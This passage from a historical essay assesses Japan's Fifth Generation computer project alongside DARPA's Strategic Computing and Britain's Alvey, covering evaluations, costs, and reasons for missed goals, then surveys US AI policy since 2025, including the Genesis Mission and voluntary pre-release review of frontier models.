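The database system Kappa came closest to the knowledge base that the planners had described. In an ordinary relational database, each cell of a table holds one item, so a protein with four known features needs four rows or a second table. Kappa could put all four features in one cell. Its parallel version, Kappa-P, divided the rows of a table among the processors, and each processor searched its own share.

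ICOT filled it with three public databases. *Demonstration Outline* gives their sizes as 60 megabytes for the amino acid sequences of proteins, 150 for protein structures, and 1 for a collection of 508 recurring patterns. Together they held about a five-hundredth of the lower 1981 target of 100 gigabytes. Kappa might have held much more, but the demonstration did not test it at anything near the planned size.

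Another program aligned proteins. Biologists do this by writing the sequences of related proteins one above another and inserting gaps until similar parts line up, which helps them work out how the proteins evolved. The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of sequences. ICOT's program started from a rough alignment and improved it step by step, with many processors trying different changes at each step. *Multiple Sequence Alignment by Parallel Iterative Aligner* gives a typical problem as 22 sequences of 80 amino acids each.

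The chip-design programs covered most of an engineer's task. They produced a circuit from a description of what it should do, placed its parts, routed the wires between them and simulated the result. These tasks are searches among a huge number of possible designs, so they suited a parallel machine.

Alain Michard of the French institute INRIA watched most of the demonstrations and was not greatly impressed by the applications. In his *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), he accepted that they were of high quality and that the system worked. But he thought researchers elsewhere had done similar things on ordinary computers, and that the programs did not clearly show what ICOT's combination of machine, language and operating system had added. Michard admitted that he was not a specialist in the field, but his point was fair, and Hermenegildo had complained in 1988 that ICOT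 seldom compared its systems with other people's.

### Targets and results

| | Target in 1981 | Result by June 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 100 to 150 million LIPS: met at the low end |
| Processors | About 1,000 in the prototype | At most 512 in one machine; 1,056 in five machines of different designs |
| Translation | 100,000 words at 90 per cent accuracy | Dropped; no translation system on show |
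| Speech | Voice typewriter and conversation with 10,000 words; identification of speakers | Dropped; no speech system on show |
| Question answering | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | HELIC-II worked on legal cases that people had prepared for it |
| Knowledge base | 100 to 1,000 gigabytes, retrieval within seconds | Kappa-P with 211 megabytes of protein data |

The targets for translation and speech probably stopped being commitments around 1982, when MITI turned a broad vision of future computers into a project to build a prototype. JIPDEC left the target figures out of its English summary that year. Koichi Furukawa later listed the planning committee's proposed goals in an account that Kahaner reprinted, and he included the thousand processors and the speed in LIPS but no application. ICOT did continue research on language, including DUALS, a program for understanding text. The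 project had also dropped the separate knowledge-base machine by 1992, since Kappa-P was a program that ran on the PIMs.

ICOT kept its targets for the machines and more or less met them, but nearly all the targets that an ordinary user would have noticed were dropped or remained far from being met.

### The judges of June 1992

ICOT invited outside researchers to an evaluation workshop on 3 June. The *Proceedings of the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* contain contributions from 18 people, most of whom worked on logic programming or theorem proving. Keith Clark, Ehud Shapiro and David Warren had designed languages or compilers that influenced the project. Hervé Gallaire had been the first director of ECRC, ICOT's closest European counterpart. Tick and Stickel had worked at ICOT.

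Shapiro described the occasion in his *Report* (1992) as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the audience. The speakers, whom he called the "Logic Programming Mafia", one after another praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT open. As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the speeches, and he wondered whether their agreement meant that the opinions were sensible after all. But the speakers could be expected to agree, since they had spent their careers on the same idea and wanted its largest laboratory to survive, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

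### Praise for the software, doubts about the machines

According to Shapiro, the speakers particularly admired the language GHC, on which KL1 was based, and the operating system PIMOS. Stickel called KL1 an elegant language that made it easy to avoid mistakes in coordinating parallel processes, and he regarded PIMOS as a massive demonstration that a logic language could handle low-level system software. Clark gave the strongest praise, writing in his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that the project had had more impact than any other in computer science. But he pointed out that nobody outside ICOT and its contractors had repeated its experiments in writing parallel programs quickly, and he wanted ICOT to document its methods so that others could repeat them.

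Most speakers thought the hardware mattered less in the long run, and some thought spending so much on it had been a mistake. They all seemed to agree that software that ran only on ICOT's own machines had less influence than it deserved.

Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States set out his verdict as questions and answers in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (1992):

| Question | Stevens's answer |
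|---|---|
| Can logic programming support a whole, useful computing system? | Yes |
| Is such a system so much easier to use that people will switch at once? | No |
| Does special hardware make knowledge-based systems faster than general hardware does? | No |
| Will the world adopt these systems as a major alternative to object-oriented ones? | Probably no |
| Did the project make Japan more visible in computer science? | Absolutely yes |

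Stickel disagreed with him about speed, and thought the special processors ran KL1 faster than standard ones. He also thought no other available machine would have suited ICOT's work better. But he expected this advantage to disappear, because makers of standard processors sold far more and could spend far more on improving them. Tärnlund defended the decision to build machines. Japan was strong in hardware, and he thought the project was an excellent place for hardware experiments.

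### What should count as success?

Gallaire had never believed that ICOT could carry out much of its grand plan, so its failure to do so did not surprise him. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he wrote that he was disappointed by the lack of "actual use". He saw little sign that customers were using the programs, that Japanese computer makers were using the technology in their products, or that other branches of computer science had changed much. He suggested that ICOT write an ordinary program such as a payroll package, with rules for pay and allowances, and compare the time, cost and speed with those of conventional methods. This was probably the most useful proposal at the workshop, because it would have tested the claim that logic programming made software easier to write.

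He still expected the manufacturers to draw on ICOT's engineers when they began building parallel computers. Feigenbaum and colleagues found the manufacturers disenchanted, mainly because the project had not produced a stream of applications that their customers wanted and had relied on a language few people used.

In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), Wolfgang Bibel of the Technical University of Darmstadt put the project's economic impact at close to zero and wrote that, by an economist's standard, it was so far a "total failure". He did not think that standard made sense for basic research, whose effects take many years to appear, and preferred to ask how the world would have differed without the project. By that test he counted it a success, because it had trained hundreds of young Japanese researchers and given Japan a new standing in the field.

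Bibel also thought the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. That seems too kind to the planners, because JIPDEC's 1981 report gave vocabulary sizes and an accuracy figure for translation, and readers could hardly have known that these were not commitments.

Stevens pointed out that Americans had judged the project both as basic research, where a negative result is useful, and as product development, where it is a failure. He was not sure what the Japanese had wanted, and he advised governments to decide what they want from a project before they start it.

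Philip Treleaven's report was mostly about Europe. He believed the project had changed how governments there organized research, making collaboration between companies and universities the norm. He advised ministers and the European Commission on such programmes, so he was well placed to see the change but also had a stake in calling it an achievement. Bibel likewise called ESPRIT, Alvey and MCC a direct consequence of the project. That is only partly true, since Alvey and ESPRIT also had motives unrelated to Japan.

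### The cost

MITI spent about 54 billion yen on the project over the eleven years to March 1993, and 2.6 billion more on the two-year follow-on. Ishikawa converted the 54 billion to $417 million, at 130 yen to the dollar. The yen was much weaker for part of the 1980s, so converting each year's spending at that year's rate would give a lower dollar figure.

Uchida's figures show how quickly the project shrank after its peak:

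| Fiscal year (from April) | Budget (billion yen) | Researchers at ICOT | Staff at contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 (October) | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 (April) | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

The 1991 budget was 7.2 billion yen, not the 7.2 million that some accounts give. About a hundred young engineers, the number usually given for the whole project, worked in its laboratory. In 1991 more than five times as many people were working on the project at computer makers and software firms.

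This was not a large sum for a national project. Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry spent about 2,150 billion yen on research and development in 1990, roughly 300 times ICOT's budget in its most expensive year. IBM alone spent about 370 billion yen in 1982, more than six times what MITI spent on the whole project and its follow-on. The Japanese makers could therefore lend engineers to ICOT without risking their businesses on logic programming. The fears of 1983 also look exaggerated by comparison.

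### Free software and KLIC

In August 1992 ICOT put 77 programs on the internet for anyone to copy. Many were written in KL1 and would not run without a PIM. Furukawa mentioned an existing KL1 system for Unix computers, but it was too slow and limited for large programs.

Michard and Clark both advised ICOT to move its software to commercial machines, but MITI and ICOT had already reached a similar conclusion. They announced the follow-on project at the same June conference, so the workshop speeches probably did little to bring it about. The follow-on began in April 1993, and its main product was KLIC, a compiler that translates KL1 programs into C, which nearly every computer can run.

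ICOT released the version for single processors in November 1993. Uchida reported 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one with Digital Equipment's new Alpha processor. A single PIM processor had reached 300,000 to 600,000 LIPS on an easy test, so an ordinary workstation now ran ICOT's language at least three times as fast as the processor ICOT had designed for it. The tests may not have been identical, but the gap is large enough to support the reviewers who doubted the value of special hardware. A PIM with hundreds of processors was still far faster than one workstation on a problem such as MGTP's quasigroups.

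The follow-on project also improved the applications. After ICOT rewrote parts of Kappa in C, Kappa ran almost as fast as ordinary database systems on a large genetic database, using a single processor. The researchers had been less satisfied with Quixote, a language for describing complicated knowledge such as legal rules, because its many features made the first version slow and unstable. They simplified it and moved it to Unix.

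By December 1994 people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had copied 12,000 files, and dozens of universities were using KLIC for teaching. Michard had suggested that the number of outside users would be a very clear sign of success, and he hoped the software might spread as Unix had in the 1980s. The copying shows interest, particularly since 60 per cent of it came from outside Japan, but it does not show that anyone built something with the software. Uchida described the use of KLIC as mainly research and teaching.

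He also wrote that one purpose of the follow-on was to give the project a "soft landing". About 30 of its researchers moved to universities between 1991 and 1993, and several universities agreed to take the PIMs. ICOT planned to close in March 1995, leaving a small team to maintain the software for a few years.

### MITI's own verdict and its next project

MITI's own assessment committee praised the project's advances in parallel software and in systems that used large knowledge bases. But, as Uchida reported, it concluded that the results were too far from market needs for companies to sell them within a few years. The ministry was judging its own programme, so this admission is more convincing than the praise. ICOT directed most of its later efforts at universities and research institutes.

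The Japanese researchers Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, answered the commercial criticism by arguing that MITI had never meant the project to make Japanese industry more competitive, but to do basic research for the benefit of the international community. This fits with what MITI's director of electronics policy said at the 1981 conference and with the decision to give the software away, but less well with JIPDEC's forecasts of wide use during the 1990s. In a further study with Hiroyuki Odagiri, *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri et al., 1997), they used the project to examine the advantages and disadvantages of government and companies doing basic research together.

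MITI had already moved on to another computing programme, Real World Computing, which started in 1992 with roughly as much money as the Fifth Generation project. Neural networks, which were not part of the 1981 design, had a large role in the new programme. Treleaven had read its planning documents and was struck by how similar they were to the Fifth Generation plan, which he still thought was the most valuable thing that project had produced. Stevens wondered whether the new programme was a step away from taking risks, though he admitted he did not know.

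## Why the three programmes missed their goals

Japan, the United States and Britain pursued similar aims through different institutions. ICOT was one laboratory with one technical idea. DARPA hired contractors to build military systems, while Alvey shared the cost of projects that companies and universities had largely chosen. People have blamed the disappointing results on cheap microprocessors, hand-written rules, logic programming, bad management and unfair expectations. A cause that fits only one programme is probably not the main one. Three cases can't settle which explanation is right, especially since the planners were watching each other, but they weaken several of them.

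### Ordinary processors caught up

Suppose engineers build a special processor that runs logic programs ten times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary processors then get 50 per cent faster every year. The special processor loses its lead after about 5.7 years, because 1.5^5.7 ≈ 10.

A machine's lead starts to shrink once engineers settle its design, before anyone can use it. Manuel Hermenegildo saw the design of PIM/p in 1988, and ICOT demonstrated its parallel machines in 1992. A tenfold lead would have shrunk to about twofold during those four years and disappeared 20 months later.

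Figures for logic programs on ordinary computers suggest that 50 per cent a year is about right. Compiled Prolog ran at 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS on a DEC-2060 mainframe in 1983, and ICOT's KLIC compiler ran KL1 at 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation in November 1993. That is an increase of 67 to 100 times in ten years, or 52 to 58 per cent a year. The comparison is rough because it mixes two languages and two kinds of computer.

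ICOT's own processors improved about as quickly on sequential programs. In the history that Kahaner reprinted, Koichi Furukawa wrote that the speed of one processor had quadrupled every three years, or 59 per cent a year. But ICOT was falling behind on parallel programs, which it had built the machines to run. Furukawa put a PIM processor at about two and a half times the speed of a Multi-PSI processor. The machines were four years apart, so the gain was only about 26 per cent a year.

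Furukawa also forecast that by 2000 such machines would fit about ten processors on one circuit board and that the board would reach 20 million LIPS, which implies about 2 million per processor. He published this in March 1993, and an ordinary workstation reached that per-processor speed eight months later.

| Date | Processor | LIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | DEC-2060 mainframe, compiled Prolog | 20,000–30,000 |
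| 1988 | One Multi-PSI processor | 80,000–240,000 |
| 1992 | One PIM processor | 200,000–600,000 |
| November 1993 | Sun workstation, KL1 | 2 million |
| About 2000 | One future inference processor, from Furukawa's forecast | 2 million |

These figures come from different tests, so the last two rows may not match exactly. But in 2000 nobody would have wanted a special processor only about as fast as a 1993 workstation.

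The American market for LISP machines had already collapsed for similar reasons. LISP machines had hardware support for LISP, much as ICOT's PSI had for Prolog. When Symbolics, the largest maker, started around 1980, fifteen researchers at MIT's AI laboratory were sharing one computer with two megabytes of memory, according to the insider's account *symbolics lisp machines*. Many buyers were therefore paying partly to have a computer to themselves. By the late 1980s they could also get that from an ordinary workstation, usually for less money.

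Symbolics lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 financial year. The industry had made perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. Roland and Shiman blame the new workstations for the collapse. Thomas Martin, a consultant who followed the AI business, also blamed the amount of training customers needed. Both causes probably mattered, because a cheaper computer doesn't help a company that has no use for the software.

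Custom hardware also caused trouble elsewhere in Strategic Computing. BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, designed a parallel computer called Monarch around several new chips of its own. It relied on DARPA's MOSIS service to make chips with very fine features, and MOSIS was years late in providing them. BBN also added to the design, costs rose, and the company ended the project in 1989. By contrast, Carnegie Mellon's Navlab III vehicle used a laptop computer from outside Strategic Computing when it went on the road.

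When Rick Stevens and Mark Stickel reviewed ICOT's work in 1992, they expected ordinary processors to beat specialised ones, and the speeds of 1993 support them. But this does little to explain why Alvey missed its goals. Plessey gave up its speech-driven word processor partly because it had no computer powerful enough to run it, so faster ordinary machines would have helped. They should have helped the other programmes' software too. The rise of the microprocessor explains why ICOT's machines had no successors, but not why nobody had a good translation program to run on the cheaper computers.

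### Knowledge written by hand

By Roland and Shiman's figures, MYCIN's builders spent twenty person-years producing 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person per year. At that rate, the 10,000 rules that JIPDEC wanted for answering questions would have taken 420 person-years. DARPA's 1983 plan called for expert systems with 30,000 rules, which would have taken about 1,260 person-years. ICOT had 90 researchers in 1989, and they also had to build computers.

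The estimate is probably too high, because MYCIN's builders were also inventing the method. But large rule bases bring a cost that small ones avoid, since a new rule can upset conclusions that used to be right. In the case that van Melle reproduced, MYCIN gave an organism a certainty of 0.74 of being E. coli and 0.70 of being bacteroides. MYCIN combined two pieces of supporting evidence, a and b, as a + b(1 − a). Suppose an expert adds a sensible new rule that supports bacteroides with a certainty of only 0.2:

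- The certainty of bacteroides rises to 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.76.
- Bacteroides moves ahead of E. coli, in this case and possibly in others like it.
- Somebody has to check those other cases and perhaps adjust older rules, which may affect further cases.

A system with 475 rules has about 113,000 pairs of rules that might affect each other, and one with 10,000 rules has about 50 million. The rules in most pairs don't affect each other, but the developers still have to find the pairs that do.

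The targets for expert systems shrank as researchers gained experience. DARPA's plan set a target of 30,000 rules running at 12,000 rules a second. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Frederick Hayes-Roth, the chief scientist at Teknowledge, gave the aim as at least 10,000 rules, running at least 100 times as fast as existing systems. When he revised the article for the 1992 edition, he did not forecast speed. He wrote that the field had no theory of how to organize knowledge so that a system could grow and stay intelligible.

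Hayes-Roth had faced this problem at Teknowledge, which DARPA hired to build ABE, a general tool for assembling expert systems from separate parts, with $1.8 million for the first two years. ABE was late and did less than planned, and he concluded that people would have to supply the intelligence needed to fit the parts together. At IntelliCorp, DARPA's other contractor for general tools, the research leader left in 1987. The remaining researchers each solved their own part of the problem, but nobody made the parts work together. Both companies went back to building systems for one customer at a time.

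Expert systems did pay off within a single well-understood subject. Digital Equipment estimated in the mid-1980s that R1, which it had renamed XCON, was saving it $40 million a year. The company knew every part that could go into its computers, and it could easily recognise a wrong order.

These programs had no knowledge outside their subject. MYCIN's Rule 36 checks an organism's stain, shape and need for oxygen. If a clerk has typed in another patient's results, the rule still adds its certainty factor of 0.6. A doctor might notice that the results made no sense for the patient being treated, but MYCIN's rules didn't include a doctor's general knowledge of patients, clerks and mistakes. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, make the same point about chess programs, which don't know that chess is a game or that they have an opponent. They add that narrow systems often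 fail completely at the edge of their ability instead of getting gradually worse.

Jack Schwartz held this view of expert systems when he cut DARPA's AI funding. The AI historian Daniel Crevier concluded that the systems were little more than elaborate reminder lists for real experts. Feigenbaum eventually conceded that the first generation was narrow, brittle and isolated. His concession carries the most weight because he had founded companies expecting the opposite.

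The explanation fits all three programmes, though not every part of them. ICOT's legal program needed people to prepare each case for it. DARPA's general tools failed, and in early 1987 GEC's four knowledge bases in the Alvey programme were not yet working together. Alvey's welfare-benefits system is a partial exception, because officials had already written the rules down, but after four years the team could show only part of the system. The explanation doesn't cover Alvey's work on chips. It covers ICOT's missing translator only indirectly, because the project dropped that target before it could test the method.

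Speech recognition provides the best contrast, because researchers there stopped trying to write down everything the program needed. As Roland and Shiman describe it, the method worked roughly like this:

1. The researchers divided spoken English into 48 basic sounds, plus silence.
2. From recordings, the program estimated how likely each stretch of signal was to come from each sound.
3. When a speaker said "turn right", the sounds fitted "right" and "write" equally well.
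4. The program had counted which words usually followed which. It had often met "turn right" and almost never "turn write", so it chose "right".

By the end of Strategic Computing, DARPA's researchers had systems that recognised 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, with moderate background noise. JIPDEC had set a target of the same vocabulary size in 1981, but ICOT had not shown a speech system.

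### Was it logic, or speed?

JIPDEC believed that slow inference was holding AI back, and it chose logic programming to speed inference up. Some critics think logic was the wrong foundation, in which case a program that used another method would do better on the same machine. Others think speed was never the bottleneck, in which case the same program would give no better answers on a machine 100 times as fast.

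The planners could have run part of this test in 1982, because a program gets 100 times as much computing if its users wait 100 times as long. They could have given an existing expert system a night to answer a question that normally took it a few minutes. If the answer had been no better in the morning, a faster machine wouldn't have improved it either. The test would have missed one benefit of speed, that researchers can try more ideas in a day, but it would have cost very little compared with designing a new computer.

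Later results suggest that slow computers held back some of the work but not all of it. Speed was clearly the bottleneck for ICOT's theorem prover, which did a month's work in three hours. The Pilot's Associate needed 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute flight. But parallel processing did not reduce the work of describing HELIC-II's cases by hand. Roland and Shiman found that, of all DARPA's AI research, computer vision gained the least from extra computing power. The machines could handle the data from the cameras, but no program could interpret the pictures as quickly and accurately as a person. They credit faster computers with much of the progress in speech, where researchers already had a method that could use the extra power.

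Extra speed also helps less than one might expect when a program has to search. If each step of a problem offers three choices, the number of cases triples with every step, so a machine 1,000 times as fast can look only about six steps further in the same time (3⁶ is 729 and 3⁷ is 2,187). AI researchers had met this difficulty well before the Japanese project. In the 1960s they wrote programs that moved coloured blocks around a table, and some hoped that similar programs would one day move rail cars around a freight yard. Faster computers with more memory weren't enough to extend the programs to that larger problem.

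The three programmes provide better evidence about logic programming, because only ICOT based its whole project on it. DARPA's contractors mostly wrote rules and descriptions of objects in LISP, and Alvey spent only about a ninth of its AI project money on logic programming. Both had trouble building systems that could reason about more than one subject, so logic programming can't be the shared cause. The comparison doesn't rule out the broader criticism that people can't write down enough of what they know in any explicit notation, whether Prolog, LISP or something else. The success of speech recognition supports that criticism.

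Cusumano reports that American experts who reviewed ICOT's progress through 1987 thought logic programming gave the project a clear direction and made it likely to meet its basic technical targets. They also worried that ICOT was neglecting LISP and neural networks. They were right about neural networks, but more attention to LISP would probably have made little difference, judging by DARPA's experience with it.

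The defenders of logic made a narrower claim than critics sometimes suggest. Kowalski valued logic programming for databases and software specification as well as for AI. Four years into the project, its researchers described logic programming as a bridge between knowledge processing and parallel computers, and said they had largely confirmed this idea. They had good evidence that logic programs could run on parallel machines, but it did not show whether logic was enough for understanding a sentence.

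ICOT's results are also a poor test of logic programming in its original form. Once the project adopted committed choice, its main language could no longer search for alternative answers as Prolog does. Ueda, who designed that language, wrote that many people thought concurrent logic programming had little to do with the rest of logic programming. Neither the fate of KL1 nor PIMOS can therefore prove whether Prolog was a dead end or would have led to intelligent machines.

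### Money, staff and deadlines

Each programme had different management problems. At ICOT, some engineers on loan took their knowledge of a program with them when they left. Cusumano found that the companies had little enthusiasm for the project, apart from Mitsubishi Electric, which agreed to build the hardware. MITI had originally proposed about twice the 50 billion yen the project received, because it expected the companies to contribute, but they sent researchers at the government's expense instead. ICOT also did much of its work in a common laboratory towards common targets, so no company could easily use the money for its own products. By 1989 the hardware was one or two years behind schedule.

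Strategic Computing had the opposite problem, with plenty of industrial contractors but no settled direction. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it. Five people ran DARPA's main computing office between 1983 and 1991, one for only two months, and DARPA had seven directors during the programme, including an acting one. Scheduled demonstrations pushed the land vehicle's builders towards methods that would pass the next test. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its managers never got the separate technologies to work together.

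ICOT had the integration that DARPA lacked, and it still did not produce a machine with general reasoning ability. Kazuhiro Fuchi led the laboratory in its first years and was still leading it in 1988. One language connected the processors to the operating system and the applications, and visitors in 1992 could see all of it working. Poor integration helps to explain why DARPA's vehicle used so little of DARPA's research, but better integration would probably not have given the vehicle a vision system that worked in autumn sunlight.

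Lack of money is also a weak explanation. Strategic Computing spent more than twice as much as the Japanese project and also missed its main goals. Budget cuts hurt some of DARPA's projects, and a richer ICOT could have hired more people to write rules. But doubling the money would at most have doubled the number of rules, and Hayes-Roth's difficulty was that nobody knew how to keep a very large rule base in order.

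Closed hardware and unusual languages hurt the programmes, mostly by keeping outsiders from using the results. Few researchers outside ICOT's projects used its PSI machines, even though many Japanese laboratories had one. In the United States, IBM refused to let other researchers have copies of RP3, a parallel computer it was developing with DARPA's support. Teknowledge wrote ABE in LISP, although General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted its expert systems in C. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on a translation, so the company eventually had to pay for that work from other funds.

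Parallel machines were hard to use even when people could get them. Gallaire warned ICOT that the difficulty of assigning parts of a KL1 program to processors might jeopardise any higher-level languages built on KL1 unless ICOT automated the job. Thinking Machines had similar trouble with its Connection Machine. One computer science student said the road to programming such computers was "littered with the bodies of graduate students", and businesses bought only about a tenth of the machines.

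Bad management is a weaker explanation for Alvey's problems than for those of the other two programmes. Its evaluators thought it had largely met its technical objectives. It was weaker at getting companies to sell the results, which its director, Brian Oakley, blamed on the British economy. Its AI projects ran into the same limits as those of ICOT and DARPA, even though it had no central machine and no yearly public driving test.

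### Basic research and public expectations

The project's defenders say it was basic research and that critics judged it by goals the public had imagined. ICOT wrote that the project had "achieved its initial goal" and ended successfully in March 1993. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, described the technical goal as a set of technologies for processing knowledge on parallel computers. By that definition, the project succeeded. The definition agrees with the short statement *Aim of the Project*, which does not mention translation or speech.

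Before the results were known, Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, told a translation conference that the project offered basic technologies for future systems, including translation systems. He was plainly not promising a translator by 1992. But he described logic programming as extremely well suited to natural language, so he was still claiming more for the project than fast parallel hardware.

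The press did exaggerate. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) described researchers working up to 16 hours a day to advance Japan "one giant step in the world of computers". According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history of AI, Fuchi later recalled that the project's early public image had been sensational. This account is second-hand, but it fits what American reviewers were writing at the time. But JIPDEC itself had published the target of a 100,000-word translator in 1981, so ICOT's supporters can fairly say only that the project dropped it early.

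This defence doesn't work for Strategic Computing or Alvey. DARPA itself published the dates and speeds to persuade Congress, and the committee that designed Alvey had promised to improve Britain's position in world markets.

### How the promised abilities arrived

Speech recognition, translation and driverless cars arrived later, mostly through programs that learned from many examples and ran on mass-produced processors. In 2004 no vehicle lasted 30 minutes in DARPA's desert race for driverless cars, but a year later five finished a course of more than 130 miles. The winning Stanford team credited its success to its emphasis on machine learning. Brachman and his co-authors, who worked on DARPA's later AI programmes, trace Google's self-driving cars to that race and Apple's Siri to another DARPA project of the 2000s.

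## How governments have planned for advanced AI since 2025

Governments chose the goals of the three 1980s programmes and paid for most of the work. By 2025 private companies were building the most capable AI systems with their own money, and governments had to plan around them. The same five questions apply to both periods: what a government expects and by when, what evidence it cites, who pays, who builds, and who can stop the work if it becomes dangerous.

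### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The proposal most like those of the 1980s came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. It published 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024. The first, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

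The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This was more definite than JIPDEC's earlier description of machines "approaching" human intelligence, but it combined two standards. A system as good as an ordinary person at everything could meet the first standard but not the second. The commission set no date and proposed no test.

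The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would have done the building. The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) quotes this recommendation. Multiyear contracts would have spared the programme the yearly bargaining that MITI went through with Japan's finance ministry.

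The evidence for a race to AGI was thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's statement that the US and China were "neck and neck", but that statement covers critical and emerging technologies in general, and the leader varies by technology. It doesn't show that China was trying to build AGI, let alone that it was about to succeed.

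John McCarthy's 1983 objection, that nobody in AI could see all the way to the end of such a project, also applies to an AGI programme. The Manhattan Project's physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible and roughly how much bomb material they needed. The case for an AGI programme is stronger than it was in 1983, because researchers now have methods that keep improving with more computing power, but nobody has shown how much would be enough.

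Congress had not created the programme by late 2026. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, it took the much smaller step of requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The White House also used the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but for a different goal.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, set out the administration's general policy. Its three signatories, who advised the president on science, AI and national security, forecast an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". They gave no dates for these and set no target for AGI. DARPA's planners had set a target speed for their land vehicle, so others could measure how far short it fell, but a forecast of a renaissance can't be checked that way.

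The plan's recommendations are easier to check because most name an agency and a task. They include a review of federal rules that hinder AI, government tests of Chinese models for censorship, and better access to computing power for start-ups and universities.

The plan's signatories wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. The introduction's only two footnotes cite an earlier executive order and a speech by the vice president. The plan later directs the intelligence agencies and others to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, which suggests that officials still wanted better evidence about the race.

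They thought the main obstacle was that large organisations, especially in health care, were slow to use the capable models that already existed. JIPDEC's planners had blamed slow machines and paid little attention to getting their results into use.

Under the plan, companies should lead in building AI, and the government should remove what slows them down. Much of the plan concerns permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and the expansion of the electricity grid. The administration's web page *AI Action Plan* lists an order of 23 July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres.

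### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, the government plan that comes closest to a government-built AI system. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to speed up science with AI, and the order does not mention AGI.

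The department is to build a platform that joins government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. A search for a new alloy might go like this:

1. A model trained on decades of federal data on materials proposes thousands of candidates.
2. AI agents test them in simulations and keep the few dozen most promising.
3. A robotic laboratory makes and measures those.
4. The results go back into the data, and the model proposes better candidates.

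The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, 90 days to identify computers and 120 days to choose the first data and models. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. The department listed 26 challenges in February 2026, and the list had grown to 33 by July.

The challenges came before the Genesis platform was finished, so they could influence its design, as Toda had advised in 1981. This order of work is better than ICOT's. It is also better than DARPA's, because Genesis can start from AI models that already work.

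The overall goal is less clear. In *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the Department of Energy promises to double the productivity and impact of American research, but there is no agreed way to measure either. The order requires yearly reports on measurable advances, publications and prototypes. If AI makes papers quicker to write, publications could double without any increase in discoveries. JIPDEC's accuracy target for translation was similarly vague.

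Darío Gil, who runs the mission, calls it a "decade-long endeavor", which would make it about as long as the Fifth Generation project. Its money comes from many places:

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies together | Over $5 billion | Committed |
| Department of Defense | Over $200 million in fiscal 2026, over $1.3 billion in 2027 | On track, according to officials |
| Companies | $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help | Committed |
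| Energy Department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027 | Requested; both chambers of Congress rejected it |
| Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | Up to $467.8 million | Senate committee's draft |

The Defense Department's figures come from FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), and most of the others come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The rows overlap, so they can't be added to get a total. The $5 billion is more than DARPA spent on Strategic Computing over ten years, after allowing for inflation.

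It is harder to tell how much of the Genesis funding is new. The White House requested $7.1 billion for the department's Office of Science for Genesis and other work, 13 per cent less than the year before. In November 2026 Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research money to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The proposed cut at least explains why scientists suspected a diversion.

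Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, found it hard to say how much total funding the Genesis Mission needed. He planned demonstrations for the White House and Congress because "Sometimes people just need to see it" (FedScoop, *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*). DARPA's managers had reasoned the same way about the land vehicle, and the demonstrations took over the engineers' time. Genesis faces less of this danger while it uses existing technology, but the danger will grow if Congress begins to judge it by what looks impressive.

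### Voluntary controls on frontier models

In the 1980s a government could stop its own programme by ending the funding, as DARPA did with its autonomous land vehicle. It can't stop a company's AI model that way, and the administration has mostly relied on making requests to companies.

An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. If a company has trained a model that is unusually good at hacking, the process works roughly as follows:

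1. The company asks the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of what the model can do in cyberspace.
3. If the answer is yes, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The company and the government choose together which partners get early access.

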